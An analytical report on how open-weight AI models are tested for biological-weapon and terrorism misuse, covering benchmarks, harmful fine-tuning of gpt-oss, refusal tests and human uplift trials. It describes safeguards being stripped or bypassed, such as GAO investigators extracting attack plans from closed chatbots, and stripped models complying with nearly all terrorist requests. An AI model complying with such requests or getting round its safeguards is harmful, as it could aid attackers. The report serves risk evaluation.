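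The experts averaged 33 per cent on fragment design, 22 on screening and 20 on the robot task. On the same tasks, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored 75, 44 and 73, and Qwen3.5, also open, scored 76, 57 and 57. The best closed models did better, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 94, 78 and 100. All the models were weakest on screening, for which no published method exists. Several closed models refused the screening task, while the open models seldom refused anything.

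These scores probably understate the experts' ability. The tasks required them to write code, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA with a dedicated tool or by hand. The experts lost some marks because of programming mistakes rather than errors in biology. A fairer trial would let them use their usual methods.

The robot task was also tried in a real laboratory. In three runs, OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model, wrote instructions for joining pieces of DNA from a commercial kit. A person loaded the instructions onto the robot and passed any error messages back to the model. All three runs produced the right DNA. This is better evidence than a multiple-choice score because the runs made a physical product, but the job was routine and the person had a working robot and all the supplies.

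Reflection ran two of the three tasks on its 13 models, with ten DNA sequences for each. It used different scoring rules, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. Three models succeeded at fragment design in every completed attempt, and Beam, in eleventh place, succeeded in 82 per cent. On screening, the best model, Kimi K3, averaged 46 per cent and Beam averaged 28 per cent. Beam's screening score rose to 52 per cent when the company counted only its best attempt out of three. An average over single attempts can understate what a user could get by trying several times, provided that the user can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

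Each task had ten sequences, so when a model is scored on how many it solves, one sequence changes the score by ten percentage points. The company also did not order any DNA, so nobody knows whether a supplier would have accepted the designs or if they would have worked.

### Training a model for harm before release

All the scores so far come from models as released. Tse and colleagues want developers to treat worst-case testing as a necessary step before release, to find out what an altered copy could do. In such a test, the developer acts as an attacker would, training a private copy of its own model towards harmful ability, and then measures the result.

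OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b was of this kind. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They made a copy stripped of its safeguards, which complied with nearly every unsafe request and kept its general abilities. Then they trained a copy for biology, giving it access to the web.

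On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the published version scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the harmful training, it scored above the expert reference of roughly 20 per cent. Anyone who had tested only the published version would have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to answer the questions.

The researchers compared the retrained model with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by margins that chance could explain. It scored below the expert reference at finding errors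 in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach "High" even after this training. A model is rated "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

That verdict is plausible, but outsiders cannot fully check it. It relied on o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert reference on three of four biology tests, so the verdict depended heavily on the fourth, which was about errors in procedures. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. OpenAI also said it had set internal thresholds for High in advance, but it did not disclose them. No novices took part in the tests, although the definition of High concerns what novices could do with the model.

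Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same harmful training, and they acknowledge that their comparison therefore underestimates what those models could do at worst. If anything, this strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, but it also means that the study did not establish an upper limit on the danger from the other models. Even the worst-case estimate for gpt-oss may be too low, because the training dataset was fairly small and the researchers did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. METR adds that the study left out attackers with more resources and the case of a biology company that retrains the model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the result.

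Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. In 2026 the American company Thinking Machines ran a version of the test on its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that copies trained to comply with harmful requests gave no new uplift on CBRN and cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. The paper gives no scores, and the company assessed uplift by testing the models, without a human trial. It also describes training the models only to comply, whereas OpenAI went on to train for biological skill. The result is therefore informative about a model trained to comply, but much less so about what a well-funded attacker could build.

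Results like these also go out of date quickly. The open models that OpenAI used for comparison in 2025 have since had several successors. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High.

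## Tests of what models will agree to do for an attacker

Someone who uses a model as released gets only the answers it does not refuse to give, however capable it is in biology. Testers measure compliance by sending a model harmful requests and grading its replies. The main such test for terrorism is the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism launched in July 2026. In its press release for the launch, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the organisation objected that government reviews of new models concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as a secondary concern.

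### The July pilot

The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open and four closed. It had listed about 150 ways of misusing AI for terrorism, and it tested 26 of them in this first run. Each test was one request in English and one reply, with no follow-up questions and no tricks to get round a refusal. The testers worded each request in three ways: the user declared a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

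DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of the responses gave what Tech Against Terrorism calls usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily turns up. The model refused outright in 57 per cent of responses, and in another 15 per cent it began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway. If none of the outright refusals contained anything usable, about a quarter of the other responses didn't either, so a count of refusals alone would somewhat overstate how helpful the models were to attackers.

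Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and with 42 per cent when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. The higher figure is the better guide to what an attacker would get, because a terrorist can lie about his purpose and a model cannot check. The lower figure mostly shows that models refuse users who declare a harmful purpose. A model that refused these requests whatever the stated purpose would also refuse real researchers.

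Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and planning. These differences seem to arise because developers trained their models to refuse the kinds of requests they expected.

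The test collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, or about 90 per model, roughly one for each kind of misuse in each wording. That is enough for the pooled percentages but gives only a rough ranking of individual models. If a model complies 30 per cent of the time, chance alone can easily move its result on 90 requests by nine points either way. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed closely by the Chinese company MiniMax. Two Mistral models ranked worst among those that still had their safeguards.

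Tech Against Terrorism concluded that whether a model was open or closed did not explain the differences in results. Falcon3's result supports this, though four closed models are a small group to generalise from. The conclusion also applies only to how models answer a single request, because the pilot did not test the account monitoring and bans that closed developers can use.

Two stripped models, which third parties had posted for anyone to download, had the worst results. One complied with 89 per cent of requests and the other with all of them. Both were among the 27 models, so they raised the overall usable share, which was 32 per cent. If each model received the same number of requests and every compliant answer from these two was usable, the share for the other 25 was about 27 per cent.

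### How the pilot judged uplift

In the pilot, uplift meant how far a model's answer went beyond public sources, whereas human uplift trials measure improvement in what people manage to do. The testers used software to run the equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, then graded the difference between that material and the model's reply. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond the search results. Nine gave at least one that the testers judged both accurate and specific enough to act on.

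The pilot answers the objection that everything is on the internet anyway better than most refusal tests do, because it includes a search. But the result depends on the quality of that search. The model's answer will look more valuable than it is if the software misses a relevant manual or forum, and less valuable if the software searches better than most people would. No person did the searching or tried to use the answers. The baseline also leaves out other AI models, so the pilot can't show what a new open model adds when models stripped of their safeguards are already in circulation.

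The organisation did the grading itself. Adam Hadley, its executive director, accepts that a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift and says that accuracy has to be judged for CBRN material. Other material, such as advice on planning or avoiding attention, often has no correct answer to check against, so the result depends more on the grader's opinion of what is usable.

Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked accuracy more thoroughly on a much smaller sample. Siegel (2026), in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, reported that the investigators bypassed the safeguards of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and obtained attack plans from them within 12 hours. They then verified the plans through research, surveillance and consultation with a bomb squad commander. They ran each model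 only once, so the exercise shows that closed models can produce such plans but not how often they do. It also suggests that a model that refuses most plain requests may still comply with someone who knows the common ways to bypass safeguards.

Hadley makes a similar point about his own figures. He regards them all as lower bounds because an ordinary user who gets a refusal will rephrase the question or try again, and the pilot allowed neither. He is right about the models' willingness to answer, but the figures aren't necessarily lower bounds on how much the models help terrorists, because the grading could err in either direction and getting an answer is only one step towards an attack.

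The outside specialists DW interviewed doubted that the answers matter as much as the percentages suggest. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, said that a would-be attacker can find bomb-making information fairly easily without AI, and that AI is unlikely to make an attack more successful, though he expects more attacks to involve AI in some way. Hadley conceded that a determined person will eventually find most of the information, but argued that models make the search faster and easier for people who would otherwise lack the time or ability. He worries more that a chatbot can act as a coach, answering questions and giving encouragement over weeks. This may well be the strongest reason to worry about chatbots and terrorism, but the pilot provides no evidence for it because a test with one question and one answer cannot measure coaching.

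### The October results and what counts as failing

By October the organisation had tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests. Fichten (2026), in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, reported that three in five failed. A model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 on the benchmark or gives even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject.

That second condition is very strict. Suppose a model responds safely to 99.5 per cent of requests about mass-casualty attacks, and the test includes 200 of them. The chance that it answers all 200 safely is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37 per cent. It would therefore fail the test nearly two times in three, and would fail a longer test more often. There is a good argument for this strictness, because an attacker can ask 200 times and may need only one answer. But October's failure rate of three-fifths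 depends on each model's worst answer, while the pilot's figure of one-third in July covers all the answers together, so the increase is not a sign that models got worse.

The failure rate also depends on which models were in the sample. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that every stripped model failed, but doesn't give their number. Three-fifths of the 130 models is 78. If 20 of the models were stripped, then 58 of the other 110 failed, or 53 per cent. If 60 were stripped, only 18 of the other 70 failed, or 26 per cent. The two percentages would give quite different impressions of how well developers train their models to refuse.

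Comparing one model before and after stripping avoids this problem. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was one of the better performers as released, scoring 97 out of 100, but it scored about three once someone had removed its refusals. The stripped version gave detailed replies about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation. Meta responded that it evaluates its models for safety and that its policies prohibit harmful use. Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards, so its answers may help an attacker less than the score of three suggests.

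According to TechCentral.ie's *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (2026), the researchers found no evidence that extremist organisations were using the tools, except for one extremist chatbot. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a separate tracker of attacks and plots that involved AI.

### Refusing dangerous biology and allowing the rest

A model could get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of harmful requests by refusing everything. SecureBio's benchmark BioTIER also includes questions that a model should answer. The organisation explains in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that nearly all use of AI in biology is legitimate and that only a narrow range of information needs protection.

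Reflection ran BioTIER on Beam and the 12 other open models in its comparison. The version it used has 398 requests that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. Of the 398, 249 relate to catastrophic biological harm and 149 to legitimate research that someone could exploit. The 144 include safe questions about sensitive topics, to identify models that refuse a request just because it mentions a virus. The panel of AI models that graded World-Class Biology also decided, by majority, whether each reply was a refusal. Replies that offered only general background or a safer alternative counted as refusals. Any real attempt to answer counted as compliance, even if the answer was wrong.

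Beam refused 64.6 per cent of the dangerous requests, Muse Glimmer 77.1 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 61.3 per cent. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9 per cent. Beam was slightly less likely to refuse requests about catastrophic harm than requests about exploitable research, when it should have been more likely to. All 13 models answered at least 97 per cent of the harmless questions, so the cautious ones lost very little usefulness. The wider results in *BioTIER* (2026), which cover 52 models, are similar. A few models refused almost all the dangerous requests, most gave substantive answers to at least some of them, and the best and worst were more than 90 percentage points apart.

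These results matter more when combined with the biology exam scores. Kimi K3, which scored highest on World-Class Biology, refused at most 35.9 per cent of BioTIER's dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads it therefore gets a model that performs well on biology questions and usually complies with dangerous requests, without having to remove any safeguards.

How willing a model appears still depends heavily on the questions it is asked. Reflection also has its own safety test, which uses human-written conversations covering 15 kinds of harm. About half are adversarial, meaning the user tries to get around the model's refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that six of the 13 models refused or redirected in each test.

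| Open model | BioTIER | Reflection's test: biological weapons | Reflection's test: violence, including terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 77.1 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| Beam | 64.6 | 83.3 | 88.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 35.9 or lower | 65.7 | 63.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.9 or lower | 63.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9 or lower | 24.4 | 35.6 |

The two biology tests rank the top three models in the same order, but the refusal rates differ widely. Kimi K3 refused 63 per cent of the biological requests in one test and at most slightly more than half that share in the other. A company or a campaigner could therefore cite whichever test supports their claim about a model's safety. Reflection trained Beam with the scoring approach it uses in its own test, which may also improve Beam's result there.

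Both tests count refusals and don't measure how useful the answers are. Reflection's test, for instance, marks a reply as a failure even if the model answered in general terms and left out the dangerous details. Tech Against Terrorism warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating", because the severity of the help matters more than how often a model declines. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic object that refusal rates can also rank models in the wrong order. They wrote 47 sets of three biology prompts, keeping the framing the same within each set and changing only the level of risk. This is roughly the reverse of the terrorism pilot, where the content stayed the same and the stated purpose changed. A model that can tell dangerous biology from harmless biology should refuse more as the risk rises, but an overall refusal rate doesn't show whether it does.

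### Refusal scores for models that anyone can strip

For an open model, all these scores describe the copy that the developer published. They are almost irrelevant to attackers who use a copy with its safeguards removed, so the value of a good score depends on how many attackers use each version.

In an invented example, a cautious model complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests and a careless one with 35 per cent, but both comply with 95 per cent once their safety training is stripped out. If one attacker in ten uses a stripped copy, the cautious model complies with 14 per cent of all attackers' requests and the careless one with 41 per cent. If half of them do, the figures are 50 and 65 per cent. If nine in ten do, they are 86 and 89 per cent, and the developer's safety training makes hardly any difference. The 30-point gap between the models shrinks in proportion to the share of attackers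 who use stripped copies.

Nobody knows that share, but stripped copies are easy to find. In September 2026 the terrorism researchers counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or unprotected. A repository is a page that holds a model's files, and several can hold versions of the same model, so the count does not measure how many different stripped models exist or how many people use them. It suggests, though, that an attacker who wants a stripped model will not have to make one. The attackers who plan most carefully are presumably the most likely to look for one, so refusals protect best against impulsive or careless people. That protection is worth having, because several of the plots that worry counter-terrorism officials involve such people.

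Stripping can make a model worse at other things, and it gets harder as models get larger, though researchers have stripped a version of Kimi K2 with a trillion parameters. The largest models also need hardware that few people own, but Hadley argues that someone who owns it could offer a stripped model as an online service, so customers would need only an account.

According to the Express Tribune, the organisation recommends independent safety benchmarks, stronger protection against the removal of safeguards, and limits on distributing modified models. Hugging Face said that it already moderates content that breaks its rules and that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. Hadley also wants developers to try removing the safeguards from their own models before release and to publish the results. He says he knows of no major open release for which a developer has done this,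 although OpenAI and Thinking Machines both trained copies of their models to comply with harmful requests. Both companies assumed that the refusals would be lost, and neither was trying to show that they would hold.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusals are this easy to remove, a developer can try to publish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge in the first place. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described this approach as common for language models. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) identifies data filtering as the specific method developers use. The document makes no claims about which safeguards work best because researchers are still working out how to measure their resilience.

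The most encouraging experiment is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The researchers filtered out text about dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons, and trained models on the rest. The filtered models matched an unfiltered one on tests of general ability but scored low on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The researchers then acted as attackers and tried to restore the knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), very roughly the text of two thousand books.

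An attacker who wants to restore filtered knowledge has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Someone who can gather and use that much specialist text probably needs the model's help less than most attackers do. *Deep Ignorance* also reports that filtering complements circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content.

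The researchers reported resistance only up to 300 million tokens, and a well-funded group could use more. They measured knowledge with exam questions, so the result, like that of any other exam, is only indirect evidence about real weapons work. The filter on gpt-oss was ineffective, which suggests that success in an experiment may not carry over to a commercial model.

The evidence is more discouraging for models trained on DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of this kind, left data on dangerous pathogens out of its training. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a study that tested how well this kind of filtering holds up. Scale AI, which took part in the study, says that harmful knowledge may persist inside such a model and that people can recover it with common techniques.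 A developer therefore has to test a filtered model by attacking it before relying on the filter. This doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, since a chatbot trained on textbooks and a model trained on genomes learn in different ways.

Filtering of training data is patchy in late 2026. Reflection removed sexual content and personal information from Beam's training data, and says it excluded exploit collections and malware source code. It plans to add filtering tailored to each kind of harm, so for now Beam's protection against misuse in biology seems to rest mainly on refusals.

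Even a perfect filter for biology would not affect most of the terrorism benchmark. Much of what the testers requested, such as help with planning or secrecy, requires abilities that a useful model needs. A model that can draw up a schedule and budget for a wedding can do the same for an attack, and a developer can't filter out that ability without ruining the model.

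## Trials of people planning with and without a model

Developers can't filter the ability to plan out of a model, so it matters how much better people plan when they have one. Human uplift trials measure this directly.

### How a trial works

The organisers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and assign them at random to two groups. One group gets a model, usually along with the internet, and the control group gets only the baseline. If participants chose for themselves whether to use a model, the more capable ones might choose it, and the effect of their ability could be mistaken for an effect of the model. Both groups do the same task, which stands in for part of an attack, such as writing a plan to acquire a pathogen. Experts grade the results without knowing who had the model. Ideally, the organisers decide in advance how large a difference would worry them,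 so that they can't change the threshold after seeing the scores.

Keeping AI away from the control group has become hard because search engines now build it into their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that control participants may also use a commercial chatbot after hours or pick up tips from people in the other group. Either would make the model look less useful than it is. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 novices, used firewalls to block AI tools for the control group.

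Most trials are also too small. If 10 per cent of novices can write a workable plan without a model and 20 per cent can with one, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few planning trials have had more than 50. A small trial may therefore find no significant difference even when the model helps.

### The first studies, in 2024

The earliest well-known trial, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), assigned 12 teams of three researchers to four invented scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and a different language model. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack.

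Four biologists and four security specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for feasibility. The final score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, which penalises a plan that is weak on either. One team scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its final score was about 2.4.

Plans by teams with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, and plans by teams with a model scored 3.30. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

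Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could help with, but their data don't support so firm a conclusion. Calculating back from their published test statistic gives a plausible range for the true effect of having a model, from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than the model. Two extra teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI scored only 2.12 and 1.25, although both had a model. A third extra team, skilled at getting round safeguards, wrote the highest-scoring plan. Its biology score came mainly from its members' careful reading of scientific papers, and its plan did not go through the formal scoring procedure, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

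One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. The study is therefore a poor guide to models whose safeguards have been removed.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that avoided this problem for half of its participants. The trial included 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. In sessions of up to five hours, participants worked through five tasks covering the stages of an attack, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task involved a different agent so that nobody would learn a complete method. Graders scored the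 answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which had been written with GPT-4's help.

GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, though the company notes that a difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. The biologists' larger gain may be due to the model they used rather than their training, because the students had the standard GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

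OpenAI treated a score of 8 as a threshold for concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant. The company said it did not know what level of accuracy would be dangerous. It also noted that ordinary significance tests are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger could do far more harm. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study's findings should count as conclusive, and the results support his view.

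The participants found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected. Since biological attacks are nonetheless rare, the company inferred that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise is probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of information.

### Closed-model developers and their thresholds

Trials of this kind were still unusual in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies and listed a trial for only one of them, Anthropic. It listed none for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), which all publish open models. It also listed none for OpenAI, presumably because the 2024 study concerned an older model.

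Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4.

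*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes the threshold for Anthropic's stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections as covering models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic released Opus 4 with these protections and Sonnet 4 without them, and called the decision on Opus 4 precautionary and provisional. Caution was reasonable, but with groups this small, chance could account for much of the gap between the two ratios. The ratios also don't show how good the plans were. Anthropic had said in March 2025 that even the best plan in an earlier trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

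In 2026 Anthropic also ran trials with trained biologists. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of outside notes on the company's report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of a virology trial. Participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful than the older Opus 4.5, but differences between the groups of participants could also explain the higher error count.

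Anthropic's current thresholds separate help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If an open-weight model became equally capable in biology, attackers could use it without safeguards.

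Amazon ran a much larger planning trial. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people, most of whom had taken a relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject, and divided them among the four CBRN fields. One group in each field planned for a day with a search engine, and another planned with an unreleased model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

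Amazon called uplift material only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, and by a statistically significant amount, for both new and revised plans. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met this standard. The biologists in OpenAI's 2024 study gained 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, just short of the 0.9 that Amazon's rule would have required.

Requiring improvement in both new and revised plans prevents false alarms but makes it easier to miss a danger. In the chemical trial, the model helped people improve the operational side of plans they already had but did not make new plans technically better, so under the rule there was no material uplift. An attacker who already has a plan would still benefit. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having four more hours to work.

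Experts also estimated how likely each plan was to succeed, but their estimates are more useful for ranking plans than for predicting deaths. On average, the technical experts gave the chemical plans written with the model an 11 per cent chance of delivering the weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties. In the historical records that Amazon used for comparison, 214 of 387 chemical plots led to the use of an agent, but only 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Even if the invented scenarios were deadlier than most real plots, the experts seem to have assumed that nearly every attack that released an agent would cause mass casualties.

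Amazon then gave the model further safety training and updated its content filter. When retested, the model no longer met the threshold for radiological weapons. Someone running an open model could undo both measures.

### Novices with several models at once

The fourfold improvement that Zhang cites in the taxonomy of attackers comes from another team's study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The team gave 57 novices eight sets of exam questions and programming tasks, including several of SecureBio's tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study therefore measured technical problem-solving that an attacker might need, not the quality of whole attack plans.

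Participants in the model condition could consult several models and compare their answers. The main ones, all closed, were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Other models were also available, but the study gives no separate uplift figure for any open model.

Novices with models got just over 17 per cent of answers right, compared with about 5 per cent for those with the internet alone. That is a difference of about 12 percentage points, or roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. The odds of a correct answer, as distinct from the share of correct answers, were 4.16 times as high with models (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is strong evidence of uplift on the tasks tested, although novices with some of the best models of mid-2025 still got more than four-fifths of the answers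 wrong.

The gains were larger on some tests. On SecureBio's pathogen test, novices scored 10.4 per cent without a model and 41.3 per cent with one, while experts without AI scored 31 per cent. On the virology test, novices' scores rose from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent with a model, compared with the experts' 22.2. These comparisons favour the novices somewhat, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had at most 30. On the ABC-Bench tasks, models helped greatly with designing DNA fragments, but nobody scored any points for getting past DNA screening, with or without a model. Models made no clear difference on a long virology task, perhaps because the organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper.

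Ten of the 57 participants, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology, answered all the questions in six of the eight task sets. They alternated between working with and without models, which controls for differences in ability, but the results still depend heavily on those ten people. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did the programming tasks, most of them just one each.

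Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent and novices using models scored 25.3 per cent, so many participants would have scored higher by copying a good model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, on which novices using models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. This exception is less convincing because a few participants had found questions from that test online.

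A model's exam score can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice today. The gap could narrow as people learn when to trust a model, or as models do more of the work themselves. Open models have also improved since the study. In Reflection's results, Kimi K3 scored about ten points higher on the molecular biology test than the study's models did alone. Kimi K3 would probably help novices with such questions at least as much as the closed models of 2025 did, but the study did not test it.

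Zhang and colleagues have too little evidence for their conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. They base it on their finding that 89.6 per cent of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. Most of the questions, however, concerned ordinary laboratory problems that a model has little reason to refuse. The figure also comes from software that searched participants' written notes for signs of difficulty. The same analysis recorded model refusals for 22 per cent of participants in the internet-only condition, even though they had no model.

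### Beam against Kimi K3

Before releasing Beam, Reflection tested open models with novices who had no background in science or technology and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten of them used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a historical pandemic influenza virus, using only the model they were given.

The specialist firm Nemesys Insights, which had also worked on Amazon's trial, listed 14 elements that a protocol should contain. An expert marked each protocol against the list. The elements made up 80 per cent of the score, and the other 20 per cent depended on how far the protocol got through the stages in order. The firm left several essential elements off the list to prevent its use as a guide, so even a perfect score would not have meant that the protocol worked.

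| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |
| Mean without the highest scorer | 0 | about 1.1 |

Almost all of Kimi K3's higher mean comes from one person, who earned 56 of the group's 66 points. Suppose each of the 20 people would have got the same score with either model. The Kimi group would still have led by at least 6.2 points whenever chance assigned both of its scoring members to it. The probability of that is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24 per cent.

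Reflection sees the trial as slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3. That may be true of the models as released, since Beam refuses many more dangerous biology requests. But Reflection does not report removing either model's refusals for the trial, so Beam's low scores could be due to refusals as much as to a lack of ability. Any safety advantage that came from refusals would disappear if someone removed them from the model.

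Reflection's main conclusion is that neither model gives novices material uplift. But every participant had a model, so the trial does not measure how much either one adds compared with using the internet alone. Comparing Beam with a strong open rival does make sense for Reflection's "Limited" rating, which depends on the narrower question of whether Beam is riskier than other open models. The trial gives no sign that it is.

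Reflection could reasonably reply that the scores were too low to leave room for much uplift. Scores can't fall below zero, so the average uplift in this sample, on this scale, was at most 0.4 points for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, even if people would have scored zero without a model. Most of these novices clearly got very little from either model in five hours.

But ten people are too few to rule out uplift for a minority. If a quarter of all novices could write a good protocol with Beam, a random group of ten would include none of them about 6 per cent of the time. The conclusion is even weaker for Kimi K3, because one of its ten users scored 56. That person may have been unusually able and might have done just as well with a search engine, or the model may have helped someone with no scientific training do much better than they could have alone. Reflection treats the score as an outlier,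 which is sensible when estimating what a typical novice gains but less so when estimating the risk of a catastrophe, since one capable attacker may be enough.

Participants also faced more restrictions than a real attacker, who could use several models along with the internet and take weeks. A third group with only a search engine would have given Reflection a baseline, but with ten people in each group, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

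## Trials of novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, is the largest test of whether a model helps untrained people with the physical work, which the planning trials did not include. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about half of them with AI models and the rest with only the internet. Few people in either group finished the main tasks. The models made no clear difference to how many did, though they seemed to help with some of the steps.

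### How the trial worked

Together, the tasks were a harmless substitute for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and multiplying, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Two others tested whether participants could handle small amounts of liquid accurately and measure RNA. Participants had a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but they had to find a method themselves and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

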